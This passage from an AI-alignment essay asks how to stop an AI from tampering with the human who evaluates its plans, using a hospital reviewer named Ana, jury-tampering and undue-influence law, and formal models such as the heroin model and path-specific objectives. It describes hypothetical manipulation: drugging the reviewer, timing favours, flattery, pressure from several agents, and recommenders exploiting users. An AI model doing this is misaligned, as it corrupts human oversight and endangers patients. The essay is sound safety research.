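A cautious AI could avoid every irreversible change to Ana's views by making sure they never changed. Ammann objects to blocking legitimate changes in values as well as to causing illegitimate ones. She argues that a society would wrongly restrict people's freedom to shape their own lives if it kept them from pursuits that might change their values. She also argues, adapting John Stuart Mill, that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable.

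Ammann thinks an AI could block such changes without anyone intending it. She builds on the philosopher Nguyen's idea that people pay less attention to whatever their explicit measures leave out. Teachers who concentrate on grades, for example, may overlook curiosity and wisdom, and so have fewer chances to notice what the grades are missing. An AI that screens job applications would apply a company's existing criteria more strictly than a human recruiter, who might meet an unusual applicant and realise that the company should be looking for something else.

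The same could happen to Ana. Suppose the AI learns in January that she accepts a two-minute blackout on a quiet ward, and stores this as her standard. In June a nurse tells her that some patients there now use electric breathing machines at night, and she starts to reject plans that risk a blackout there. An AI that protects the January standard would treat her new verdicts as errors. It might keep acting on the old ones, or it might prevent the change by keeping reports about the ward from her. In the second case, her views would stay as they were in January without anyone drugging her or lying to her, but she would be a worse evaluator than if the AI had left her alone. An AI can therefore tamper with someone by preventing her views from changing.

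One reader of Ammann's essay objected that people don't want their most basic values to change, and that only their views about how to serve those values should change. On this view, the AI could hold Ana's concern for patients fixed and let her opinion of blackouts vary, which gives the right answer about the breathing machines. The reader conceded that people are bad at telling the two apart. Ana may not know whether her caution is a means of protecting patients or something she values in itself, and an AI that held only her basic values fixed would have to decide which it is for her.

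The AI could instead keep a record of Ana's January verdicts and ask her to explain any new verdict that differs. In June she could point to the breathing machines. After an implant, she might only be able to say that blackouts no longer bother her, and the hospital would then have reason to ask a colleague to review her approvals. The method would raise some false alarms, because Ana can't always explain what she has learned from practice.

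## How do courts and regulators protect people whose judgement others rely on?

Courts have long faced the same problem the hospital has with Ana. A jury's verdict can send someone to prison, so many people have a reason to try to change how jurors think. Courts let lawyers spend whole trials trying to change jurors' minds, often by appealing to sympathy or anger, but someone who makes the same appeal in a private letter to a juror may be committing a crime.

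### A letter to a juror

Under Title 18 of the US Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), anyone who writes to a federal juror to influence the decision in a pending case faces a fine, up to six months in prison, or both. This applies even if the letter is true and well argued and contains no threat or bribe.

A more serious offence, in the US Code's *Influencing or injuring officer or juror generally*, is trying to influence a juror "corruptly", or by threats or force. It usually carries up to ten years in prison. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Obstruction of Justice* (2021), a model instruction for federal judges in the western United States, prosecutors must prove that the defendant tried to influence the juror and intended to obstruct justice. That intention must be substantial, but it needn't be the only or main one. A similar rule could apply to an AI that suggests coffee both because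 Ana is tired and because it wants her approval.

Neither offence requires proof that the juror's mind changed. The effect matters more when a court decides whether a verdict can stand, but even then the defendant doesn't have to prove it. In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), a US Supreme Court case about tax evasion, someone told a juror he could profit from a verdict in the defendant's favour. The juror told the judge, who asked the FBI to investigate. The judge and prosecutors apparently decided the remark was a joke, and Remmer learned of it from the newspapers after the jury had convicted him.

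The Court ruled that any private contact with a juror about a pending criminal case is presumed harmful, unless it follows the court's known rules and all the parties know about it. The government can rebut the presumption, but only at a hearing where the defendant can take part. The Court also worried that a visit from an FBI agent investigating the contact during a trial might itself sway a juror.

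In *Turner v. Louisiana* (1965), two deputy sheriffs were the main prosecution witnesses in a murder trial and also helped look after the jury. Over three days they ate with the jurors, chatted with them and drove them to restaurants. Both testified that they hadn't discussed the case. The US Supreme Court still overturned the conviction and death sentence, because the verdict depended on whether the jurors believed the deputies, and so much friendly contact was bound to make the jurors trust them more. Justice Clark dissented, arguing that nobody had shown any harm.

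*Turner* is the closest of these cases to Ana's situation. An AI that answers her questions, organises her day and also submits plans for her approval is in much the same position as the deputies. Even if it always discussed the generator plan fairly, it could still benefit from the trust it had earned through its other work for her.

### Why courts don't measure the effect

In *Turner*, the Court said that evidence against a defendant must come from the witness stand in a public courtroom, where the defence can cross-examine whoever gives it. In *Parker v. Gladden* (1966), it applied this rule to remarks that a bailiff, a court officer, had made to jurors. It called the remarks "private talk" because the defendant never had the chance to challenge them.

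The rule depends much more on whether the other side can answer an influence than on how strong the influence is. In *Clyde Mattox v. United States*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1892, someone had read a newspaper article to jurors while they were deliberating in a murder case. The article called the evidence against Mattox very strong and reported that the prosecutor's speech had made his friends give up hope. The jurors had been allowed to hear the speech itself, which was presumably more moving than a summary of it, but Mattox's lawyer had been in the room to reply. He had no such chance with the article.

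A bailiff had also told some of the jurors that this was the third man Mattox had killed. The Court held that jurors could testify that these things had happened, but not about how far they had been swayed. Its reasoning was partly practical. The other eleven jurors can confirm or deny one juror's claim that a newspaper was in the room, but nobody can check his claim that it changed his mind. If such testimony were allowed, a single juror could undo the verdict of all twelve, and the losing side would have a reason to pressure him after the trial.

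Another reason to distrust such testimony is that a juror might sincerely swear that an article had no effect on him and be wrong.

Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) now contains a version of the *Mattox* rule, and courts apply it strictly. In *Warger v. Shauers* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a party couldn't use one juror's account of the deliberations even to show that another juror had lied during jury selection.

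The drawback of this approach is clearest in *Tanner v. United States* (1987), a fraud case. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a juror said after the trial that the jury had been "one big party". He said that seven jurors drank at lunch, four, including himself, regularly smoked marijuana, two took cocaine, and some kept falling asleep in the afternoons.

The Court refused, by five votes to four, to let jurors testify about any of this. It held that drink and drugs taken voluntarily are no more an "outside influence" than a virus or a lack of sleep. It also feared that juries might not survive constant investigation of their verdicts, and pointed to other protections: lawyers question jurors before a trial, everyone in court can watch them during it, and jurors can report one another before they reach a verdict. Justice Marshall replied in dissent that questions before a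 trial can't reveal who will take cocaine during it, and that these jurors had gone to a parking garage to avoid being seen. Grant (2023), in *Holding Juries Accountable*, considers the ruling a reasonable reading of the rule's text but a remarkable one given what the jurors had done.

So sending a juror a polite letter is a crime, but a verdict may stand even if a juror used cocaine. That distinction would be absurd in Ana's case, because her patients are in equal danger whether the AI drugs her or she drugs herself. Courts have an excuse, because they have to guess at the damage. A jury decides one case and then disbands, and nobody has an independent record of the right answer. Ana reviews plans for years, so the hospital can measure at least some of the damage with test plans and has less reason to rely on the channel alone.

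### Wills, contracts and a teacher without sleep

Judges protect wills by looking for undue influence, which is pressure or abuse of trust that replaces a person's own decision. They can't insist that everyone argue in open court, because families talk in private. In the English case *Hall v Hall* (1868), the judge accepted that relatives may appeal to a will-maker's affection, gratitude or pity, but not apply pressure that would "overpower the volition without convincing the judgment". This test is much more lenient than a rule against bypassing reason, and it would certainly allow the photograph of a quiet ward.

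The Californian case *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) lists the usual warning signs that someone was unfairly pressured into a contract. Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, and he had gone forty hours without sleep when his superintendent and principal came to his apartment and urged him to resign at once. By his account, they told him there was no time to consult a lawyer. He signed, the criminal charges were later dismissed, and he sued to undo the resignation. The appeal court let the claim go ahead. It looked for a person who was unusually easy to sway and for excessive pressure on him. Signs of such pressure included an unusual time or place, a demand to finish immediately, several persuaders against one, and no independent adviser.

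An AI could produce most of these signs without saying anything false. It could send Ana the generator plan at the end of a night shift, mark it urgent, and have three other agents write in support.

Someone who challenges a will for undue influence normally has to prove it. But many American courts presume undue influence if a person the will-maker trusted helped arrange the will and gained from it. English courts make a similar presumption for gifts and contracts, though not for wills, when one side trusted the other and the deal is hard to explain by ordinary motives. The side that benefited must then show that the other decided freely, usually with evidence of independent advice.

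This seems a sensible way to treat an AI that Ana depends on and that gains from her approval. If she had to prove undue influence, she would need evidence of something she may never have noticed. It is fairer to make the AI's developer show that she decided freely, and a review by a colleague whom the AI doesn't advise would be good evidence.

### Drugging a defendant for trial

Courts have also had to decide when the state may use a drug to restore someone's capacity for a legal role. The leading American cases are about defendants, who don't judge anyone but do have to follow the evidence, instruct a lawyer and decide whether to testify.

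David Riggins was awaiting trial in Nevada for murder when he complained of hearing voices. A psychiatrist prescribed Mellaril, an antipsychotic drug, and gradually raised the dose to 800 milligrams a day, which another psychiatrist later testified was enough to "tranquilize an elephant". Riggins planned to plead insanity and asked to stop the drug until the trial was over, partly so that jurors could see his true mental state. The trial judge refused in a one-page order that gave no reasons, and the jury convicted Riggins and sentenced him to death.

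In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the US Supreme Court reversed Riggins's conviction because the trial judge had allowed him to be forcibly medicated with Mellaril without finding that the drug was necessary or considering alternatives. The drug might have changed what Riggins said on the stand, how well he followed the trial and what he told his lawyer. The Court didn't require him to prove that it had, because any claim about how the trial would have gone without Mellaril would be pure speculation. Expert testimony about how the drug affected his manner didn't solve the problem. Jurors could perhaps allow for his drowsy appearance, but they couldn't know what testimony he would have given without the drug. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, compared forced medication of a defendant to tampering with evidence.

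Charles Sell was a former dentist who had once told doctors that communists had contaminated the gold he used for fillings. Prosecutors charged him with fraud and later with attempted murder, a magistrate found him incompetent to stand trial, and he refused antipsychotic drugs. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government may medicate a defendant by force solely to make him competent, but only if a court finds that:

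1. Important government interests are at stake, such as trying someone for a serious crime.
2. The drug is substantially likely to make him competent, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that seriously interfere with his ability to help his lawyer.
3. Less intrusive treatments are unlikely to work about as well.
4. The drug is in his best medical interest.

The Court expected that these conditions would rarely be met. It threw out the order to medicate Sell because the experts had mostly discussed whether he was dangerous. They hadn't asked whether the drug would sedate him, slow his reactions to events in court or make him less able to show emotion. The Court also let him appeal before the trial, reasoning that an acquittal couldn't undo medication he had already received.

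The second condition is the most useful for evaluators because it separates restoring an ability from changing how a person uses it. A drug could make Ana alert enough to read a wiring diagram but also make her indifferent to blackouts, and under a rule like *Sell*'s the hospital would have to investigate both effects. The third condition would usually settle her case earlier, though, because the hospital can let her sleep or give the plan to someone else. Similarly, a judge would replace a juror with an available alternate rather than medicate her to keep her on the case.

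### Rules for technology

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing AI tampering directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique is intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

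Article 5 covers harm to other people as well as to the person the AI manipulates. If an AI deceived Ana into approving a flawed plan, the ban could apply because of the danger to patients, even if she came to no harm. Because a harmful effect can be enough, national regulators needn't always prove intent. According to the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its developer wanting it to, for instance by gaming human feedback. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

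But unlike jury law, Article 5 requires evidence that an influence impaired someone's decision and did serious harm. A regulator would struggle to prove either effect for one reassuring photograph, or for an accurate argument that an AI picked from a thousand drafts. It also isn't clear that picking an argument this way would count as a manipulative technique.

Human rights law is less developed. Istace (2023), in *Protecting the mental realm*, found no explicit human right to mental autonomy or mental privacy, and almost no case law on the right to freedom of thought. Some treaties mention mental integrity, but courts have said little about what it covers. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025), in *The Right to Personal Integrity*, contrast this with the law on bodily integrity. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, taking a saliva sample from someone against his will interferes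 with his bodily integrity, although the state can often justify it. But it is still unsettled whether secretly giving someone antidepressants to make her happier infringes her mental integrity.

On the dominant view, freedom of thought is an absolute right, so a state can never justify infringing it. If "thought" covered every mental state, the right might prohibit ordinary advertising outright. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, report that the drafters of the main UN treaty on civil and political rights saw this problem and agreed that the right should not prohibit ordinary persuasion. Ligthart and colleagues look for guidance in the European Court of Human Rights' decisions on religious conversion, which allow people to discuss their beliefs with others but not to use brainwashing or put improper pressure on people in distress.

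Some governments have started to write rules specifically about the brain. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it, and UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation sets standards for states to work towards, but it isn't binding like a treaty.

Most of these rights belong to the person whose mind someone changes, so, like consent, they leave out the people who rely on that person's judgement. Ana's patients, for example, couldn't invoke her right to mental integrity on their own behalf. Jury law is better suited to oversight in this respect because it protects the verdict for the sake of the people who depend on it, so a juror's consent doesn't make a bribe legal.

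### No opponent and no judge

A hospital could easily copy the outward form of jury law. It could require the AI to send Ana everything about a plan through one recorded channel and treat any other contact about the plan as tampering, however harmless it looked. This would rule out the coffee that the AI offers only before certain reviews. An AI that is supposed to stay out of Ana's moods and habits also could not justify the month of praise.

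The channel works in court, however, because both sides use it. A prosecutor may spend weeks looking for the most persuasive argument, but the defence lawyer does the same and will tell the jury about the test that the prosecutor left out. Nobody has the job of arguing against the AI's generator plan when the AI submits it, so even a completely open record of the AI's case would be one-sided.

The hospital could appoint an opponent, such as an engineer, to find the plan's faults. A human might be outmatched, as the elite debaters were, so the opponent would probably need an AI too. Two AIs from the same developer might share blind spots, or both might do better when Ana approves, in which case the second would not provide real opposition.

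Ana would also need something like a judge. In a trial, the judge can keep a prejudicial photograph from the jury, which is safer than asking jurors to ignore it after seeing it. Ana can't do this for herself, because she would have to see the material to decide whether she should see it. Somebody else would have to screen what reaches her and read the record of her contacts with the AI, and that person could also become a target. The screening could affect her judgement too. An engineer who knows that her managers read every exchange may start approving what she thinks they want. In *Remmer*, the Court feared that FBI scrutiny could influence a juror in much the same way.

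## Can the boundary be written as a formula?

Courts can leave hard cases to a judge, but designers have to write down an AI's training objective in advance. If they could define tampering mathematically, they could build the definition into the objective, and the hospital would rely less on someone to screen what reaches Ana. A natural first attempt is to have the AI treat people's preferences as fixed facts that it can learn about but not change.

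### The heroin model

*Heroin model*, by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, shows how this attempt can fail. In its example, an AI can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The AI tries to do what the person prefers, and it infers those preferences from their behavior, assuming they are rational.

At first the AI knows little about people, except that they generally think heroin is bad. It gives a 45% probability to a strong dislike of heroin, which would make the injection worth −2 and its absence worth 2. It gives another 45% to a mild dislike, which would make those values −1 and 1. Even if the remaining 10% all went to a strong liking, which would make the injection worth 2, the injection would have an expected value of 0.45(−2) + 0.45(−1) + 0.1(2) = −1.15. Leaving the person alone would be worth 1.15, so the AI does that.

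Then the AI learns exactly how people behave. After an injection they desperately seek more heroin, and without one they mildly avoid it. If people are rational, only a compound preference explains both facts: they strongly want heroin after an injection and mildly want to avoid it otherwise. Under that preference the injection is worth 2 and leaving the person alone is worth 1, so the AI forces the drug on people, treating them worse than it did when it predicted their behavior less accurately.

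In the AI's model, the person's preferences haven't changed, because they had the compound preference all along. Most of us would say that the heroin overwrote what the person wanted. But both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so the AI can't discover its mistake by watching the person for longer.

In the comments on *Heroin model*, one reader disputed that this was manipulation. Suppose we subtract 1,000 from every value that applies after an injection. The person would still seek heroin just as hard after being injected, so the AI couldn't tell the new values from the original ones, but an AI acting on the new values would never inject anybody. So the AI's behavior depends on its starting assumptions. Armstrong replied that he had taken the frantic search for heroin as evidence of a high reward. The reader asked why it wasn't evidence of how bad it is to go without, and Armstrong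 called this a good point.

The reader proposed looking at whether people try to bring about the injection or prevent it. If they do neither, the AI should value both branches equally and would have no reason to interfere. This seems sensible for events that people can see coming, but people can't resist an AI that drugs them in secret. Armstrong also thought the outcome would be worse than addiction. Once a person depends on heroin, the AI could offer more of it in exchange for a "yes" to any question about what they really want, which would make them useless as an evaluator.

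Other comments show that the pattern of behaviour reveals little about whether an influence is legitimate. If a drug did nothing except cure its own withdrawal symptoms, it would be rational to avoid the first dose and seek the second. If the AI gives someone a single sock and they go looking for another, the formal structure is the same as with heroin, but nobody would object.

### Planners and rewards

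Armstrong next allowed for people who don't act in their own interests. He described a person by a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward *R* measures how good each outcome is for the person, and the planner *p* is the process, rational or not, that turns this reward into behaviour. A pair fits the evidence if the planner, given the reward, produces what the person does.

In his example, an AI can secretly inject someone with heroin. If it does, the person then chooses more heroin, and if it doesn't, they choose a feast. Measured by pleasure, heroin is worth 1 and the feast 1/3. Measured by enjoyment, which is pleasure that people commonly endorse as genuine, heroin is worth 0 and the feast 1/2. A rational person who wanted only pleasure would choose heroin even without the injection, and one who wanted only enjoyment would choose the feast even after it. Neither pair fits, but three others do:

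- a rational planner with a "twisted" reward, which is pleasure after an injection and enjoyment otherwise;
- an overridden planner with the twisted reward, where an overridden planner is rational until the injection and then picks heroin whatever the reward is;
- an overridden planner with enjoyment as the reward.

Armstrong proposed to measure how far an AI's action *A* overrides someone by their regret:

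*V*\*(*R*|*A*) − *V*<sup>π</sup>(*R*|*A*)

*V*\* is the most reward the person could get after the action, and *V*<sup>π</sup> is what they get by behaving as they actually do. After the injection, the three pairs give these results:

| Planner and reward | Best possible | Actual | Regret | Best action for this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, twisted | 1 | 1 | 0 | Inject |
| Overridden, twisted | 1 | 1 | 0 | Inject |
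| Overridden, enjoyment | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Don't inject |

So regret exposes the injection only if we already know that enjoyment is what matters to the person. In the second row, regret is still zero even though the drug has taken away the person's choice. Armstrong suggested an alternative test that would catch this case: whether the person would have behaved differently after the action if their reward had been different. This is close to Douglas's test of whether a mental process is sensitive to reasons. But Armstrong's test needs the right planner, which we can't identify from behaviour because all three pairs predict the same behaviour.

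This difficulty is general. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour can't be split uniquely into a planner and a reward. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because it still leaves planner-reward pairs that would lead an AI to serve the person badly. Designers therefore have to add normative assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

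An AI that learns how people turn their preferences into actions also learns their weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender that earns reward when users watch to the end. A version that knew both what users liked and which tricks worked on them got users to finish about 77% of the time, compared with 46% for a version that always picked the video users would like best. The first version left users at −2.4 and the second at +3, on a scale where 0 means spending the time on something else.

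Armstrong himself noticed another flaw in the regret measure. It compares people with an ideal version of themselves, so it attributes every human failing to the AI. Suppose Ana reviews 50 sound and 50 flawed plans and earns one point for each correct verdict. With the approval rates from the earlier comparison of sleep and a euphoriant, she scores 55 when exhausted, 80 after a good night's sleep and about 52 on the drug. A perfect reviewer would score 100, so her regret is 45 if the AI leaves her tired, about 48 if it drugs her and still 20 if she has slept well. The measure therefore hardly distinguishes leaving her tired from drugging her. An AI that had to reduce her regret to zero might dictate her verdicts, and she would no longer be checking the plans herself.

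Armstrong also tried a test that doesn't depend on knowing what people really want. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI that tries to turn people into fanatics for whichever goal it can satisfy most easily. A small change in how the AI scores the goals would make it try to create a different kind of fanatic. So if people's final values depend heavily on such details of the AI's objective, something has gone wrong. The test fails if the AI turns people into yes-men who agree to anything, because yes-men would suit almost any objective. An AI seeking Ana's approval would have an incentive to turn her into one.

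### Preferences that the AI can change

The heroin model goes wrong partly because the AI can't represent a change in what someone wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that includes such changes. A Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI that acts step by step, has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities that actions lead from one situation to another, and a single reward function. The paper's version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state, written θ, covers everything about the person that affects their evaluations, including beliefs, moods and preferences. Each θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and the AI's actions can move the person from one θ to another.

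In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three days, the total depends on which Bob does the judging:

| Who judges each day | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories daily |
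|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is that day | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

An AI that follows Bob's preferences day by day would convert him, but not if it planned only two days ahead, because his initial distress would cancel out his later pleasure. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for changes that can't be undone. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward than the old ones, an AI that follows current preferences will have a reason to change the person, provided it plans far enough ahead.

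They compare eight objectives, none of which works everywhere:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Invites influence, as with Bob |
| Final | The person's at the end | Invites even more, since earlier objections don't count |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the AI | Can still invite influence, and gives up on improving on those preferences |
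| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the AI must leave their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Allows quick tricks such as clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

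If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, an objective based on his initial preferences gives the AI a reason to keep him one. Such an objective can also give the AI a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a strong ambition to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry, which he will then hate. The natural-shifts objective leads to the same result, because without the AI Derek would have kept his ambition and never acted on it.

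Carroll and colleagues think the final-preferences objective resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so training also rewards the reply for shifting their opinions in its favor.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the most cautious of the eight. The AI may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it must choose one for which no other passing policy scores higher on one reward function without scoring lower on another. This rules out converting Bob. But the rule also counts reward functions that the person could acquire only through tampering, and any one of them can block an action. If a drugged Ana would prefer to stay as she is, that preference could stop the AI from helping the real Ana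 to sleep, even if nobody ever gives her the drug.

### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is lying on the couch, tired. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone, and in this state she doesn't want to be nudged. Once exercise has given her energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and would object.

Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to get Diana off the couch, though some would call that paternalistic. But an objective that depends only on the reward functions and how they change must treat Bob and Diana alike, so if the two cases need different treatment, it will get at least one of them wrong.

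One reply is to add the missing facts, such as that exercise is healthy and that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues answer that designers could never include everything that might matter, and that methods for learning rewards could still produce identical numbers for two cases we judge differently. Adding facts works better in Ana's case, as long as the influence hasn't changed what she counts as a good plan, because the hospital can add her record on plans of known quality.

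### No credit for a changed evaluator

Designers could try to make sure that the AI gains nothing from changing the evaluator, so that they don't have to decide which changes are good. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and gives a person's political beliefs as one example. The paper's method gives the AI credit for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part.

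To score an action, the AI first works out what state the delicate part would have been in after a default action, such as doing nothing. It then calculates its reward as if the delicate part were in that state, regardless of the action's real effect on it. The score is *U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>ā</sub>), where *a* is the action, *ā* is the default, and *Z*<sub>ā</sub> is the state of the delicate part after the default. Christiano similarly defined approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened.

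Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is the delicate part, the robot values the short way as if the person were still on the path. That value is zero, so the robot takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, the robot will use the short way. Its objective doesn't reward it for keeping the person on the path or for pulling them out of the river.

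Ana's sleep raises the same issue. Suppose the AI earns one point whenever she approves a plan, her state of mind is the delicate part, and she is exhausted. It can do nothing, dim the lights so that she sleeps well, or slip her the euphoriant. With the approval rates from before, its expected points are:

| Action | Ordinary objective, sound plan | Ordinary objective, flawed plan | Path-specific, sound plan | Path-specific, flawed plan |
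|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Dim the lights | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Give the euphoriant | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The path-specific AI has no reason to drug Ana, which is a large improvement. But it also has no reason to help her sleep, because it gets no credit for her being rested. The hospital could reward it separately for dimming the lights, but someone would first have to decide that sleep is a good influence. If the hospital instead classified her tiredness as not delicate, the AI would help her sleep before she reviews its sound plans and leave her exhausted before she reviews the flawed ones, as it did with the coffee.

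### Which Ana is the baseline?

The calculation has to put some version of Ana in place of the real one. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose it. The designers can freeze the delicate part as it is now, use a rule for how it normally develops, or work out how it would develop if a trusted policy were acting in the AI's place. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.)

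For Ana, freezing means an exhausted reviewer. A rule about her normal habits might predict a short night, after which, let us suppose, she approves 70% of sound plans and 35% of flawed ones. And a trusted policy might be that of a considerate assistant who always dims the lights, which gives a well-rested Ana. The choice affects more than sleep, because it also determines how much the AI gains by repairing a flawed plan before she sees it:

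| Baseline | Approves the flawed plan | Approves the repaired plan | Gain from the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is now | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Ana after her usual short night | 35% | 70% | 35 points |
| Ana with a considerate assistant | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

If the AI would give up as much as 20 percentage points of approval to avoid the repair, it will fix the plan under the second and third baselines but not under the first. A bad baseline can therefore make the AI's work worse even though the AI does nothing to Ana.

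Farquhar and colleagues regard the trusted policy as the most principled choice where designers can simulate it. But someone still has to decide which policy to trust. We would trust the considerate assistant because it dims the lights and doesn't drug Ana, which means we already think that influencing her through sleep is legitimate and influencing her through the euphoriant is not.

The designers also have to decide which parts of Ana's mind are delicate. If they include her beliefs about the batteries, the AI gets no credit for telling her about a passed test, but if they leave those beliefs out, it gets credit for a misleading graph as well. MONA, a later method from Farquhar and colleagues, avoids this decision because it sets the boundary after the current step instead of around part of her mind.

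Even a well-chosen baseline removes only the AI's incentive to change the delicate part, which may still change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system that recommended articles to ten types of user, all designed to grow more interested in whatever they saw. When the method treated user preferences as the delicate part, they drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But the preferences still drifted, and did so to some extent even when the system picked articles at random. The method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Ana's skill at reading wiring diagrams is not stable, since she can lose it if the AI stops including them.

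In practice, there is also a measurement problem. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't isolate an effect along only one path, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. For a real Ana, they would have to predict how she would have judged a plan in a state of mind she was never in.

### Newer attempts

Some of this is easier when the one being influenced is a machine. *Resist and Update* (2026) applies a path-specific method to language models, which tend to give in when users push back. Making a model more stubborn in general also makes it ignore good evidence, so the method instead holds part of the model's internal state to a reference taken from a counterfactual run of the same model. It was the only method tested that let evidence change the model's answer while resisting pressure. This selectivity comes from the choice of reference, so this method also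 depends on its baseline. Pressure and information are hard to separate even in an experiment, because a single sentence of disagreement may contain both. The hospital can't use this method on Ana, because it can't run her twice or hold part of her brain fixed.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what an AI should do when people's moral judgements shift over time. If later judgements reflect better-formed preferences, the AI should give them more weight, but if the shift is random, training should smooth it out. Designers have to know what caused the shift to choose between these methods.

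Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will change people and propose to limit how much. They compare the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy. The distance between the two must stay below a maximum at each step, and the sum of these distances over all steps must stay within an influence budget. Among other constraints, the AI must not make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate, which would rule out a forged graph.

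A budget limits the size of a change but not its direction. Kanwal and Tran allow designers to measure distance by how people would act in a fixed set of choices, so we can add up the percentage-point changes in Ana's approval rates. When she is exhausted, a good night's sleep changes her approval of sound plans by 20 points and of flawed plans by 30, a distance of 50. The euphoriant changes them by 35 and 42, a distance of 77. Suppose the photograph of a quiet ward raises her approval of sound plans by 6 points and of flawed plans by 7, a distance of 13. A budget of 40 would stop the AI from drugging her, but it would also forbid the sleep and allow the photograph.

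These figures depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the considerate assistant, a good night's sleep uses none of the budget and leaving Ana exhausted uses 50. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline varies with the setting, so an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change. They leave designers to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the budget.

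## Can an AI learn the boundary from human judgements?

Designers who can't write down a formula for tampering could try showing an AI many examples of what people accept and reject. The aim would be for the AI to form a learned concept, a category that it then applies to cases unlike the examples. Children learn what counts as rude in a similar way. Adults correct them often enough that they can apply the idea to new situations without ever hearing a definition.

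### What the examples leave open

Suppose the hospital trains an AI on 10,000 of Ana's past verdicts. Each record contains a plan, the material she read about it and her decision. Nobody drugged her during those years, and she has no implant. The AI could learn to aim for what Ana would approve using her own judgement, or for whatever gets her to say yes. Both aims fit the records. They differ when a flawed plan comes with a secret dose of the euphoriant, because Ana would reject the plan using her own judgement but would say yes under the drug.

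Another 10,000 records of the same kind wouldn't help. For each new observation, a learner that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies its odds between two hypotheses by how many times more probable the observation is under one than under the other. If both predict every verdict equally well, the multiplier is always 1 and the odds never change. An AI can't identify people's preferences from their behaviour alone, for much the same reason.

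Real records would probably favour the wrong concept, because they would include some flawed plans that Ana approved late at night and would have rejected in the morning. Suppose the learner expects whichever concept is correct to match her verdicts 95% of the time. Each of these late-night approvals then multiplies the odds in favour of "whatever gets Ana's yes" by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Five of them would reverse starting odds of a million to one against that concept.

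The hospital could add examples of tampering and have a panel label them. If the panel labels good arguments as acceptable and secret drugs as unacceptable, the AI can rule out "whatever gets Ana's yes". But at least three other rules would still fit:

| Rule the AI might learn | Good argument | Secret euphoriant | Photograph of a quiet ward | Coffee Ana asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
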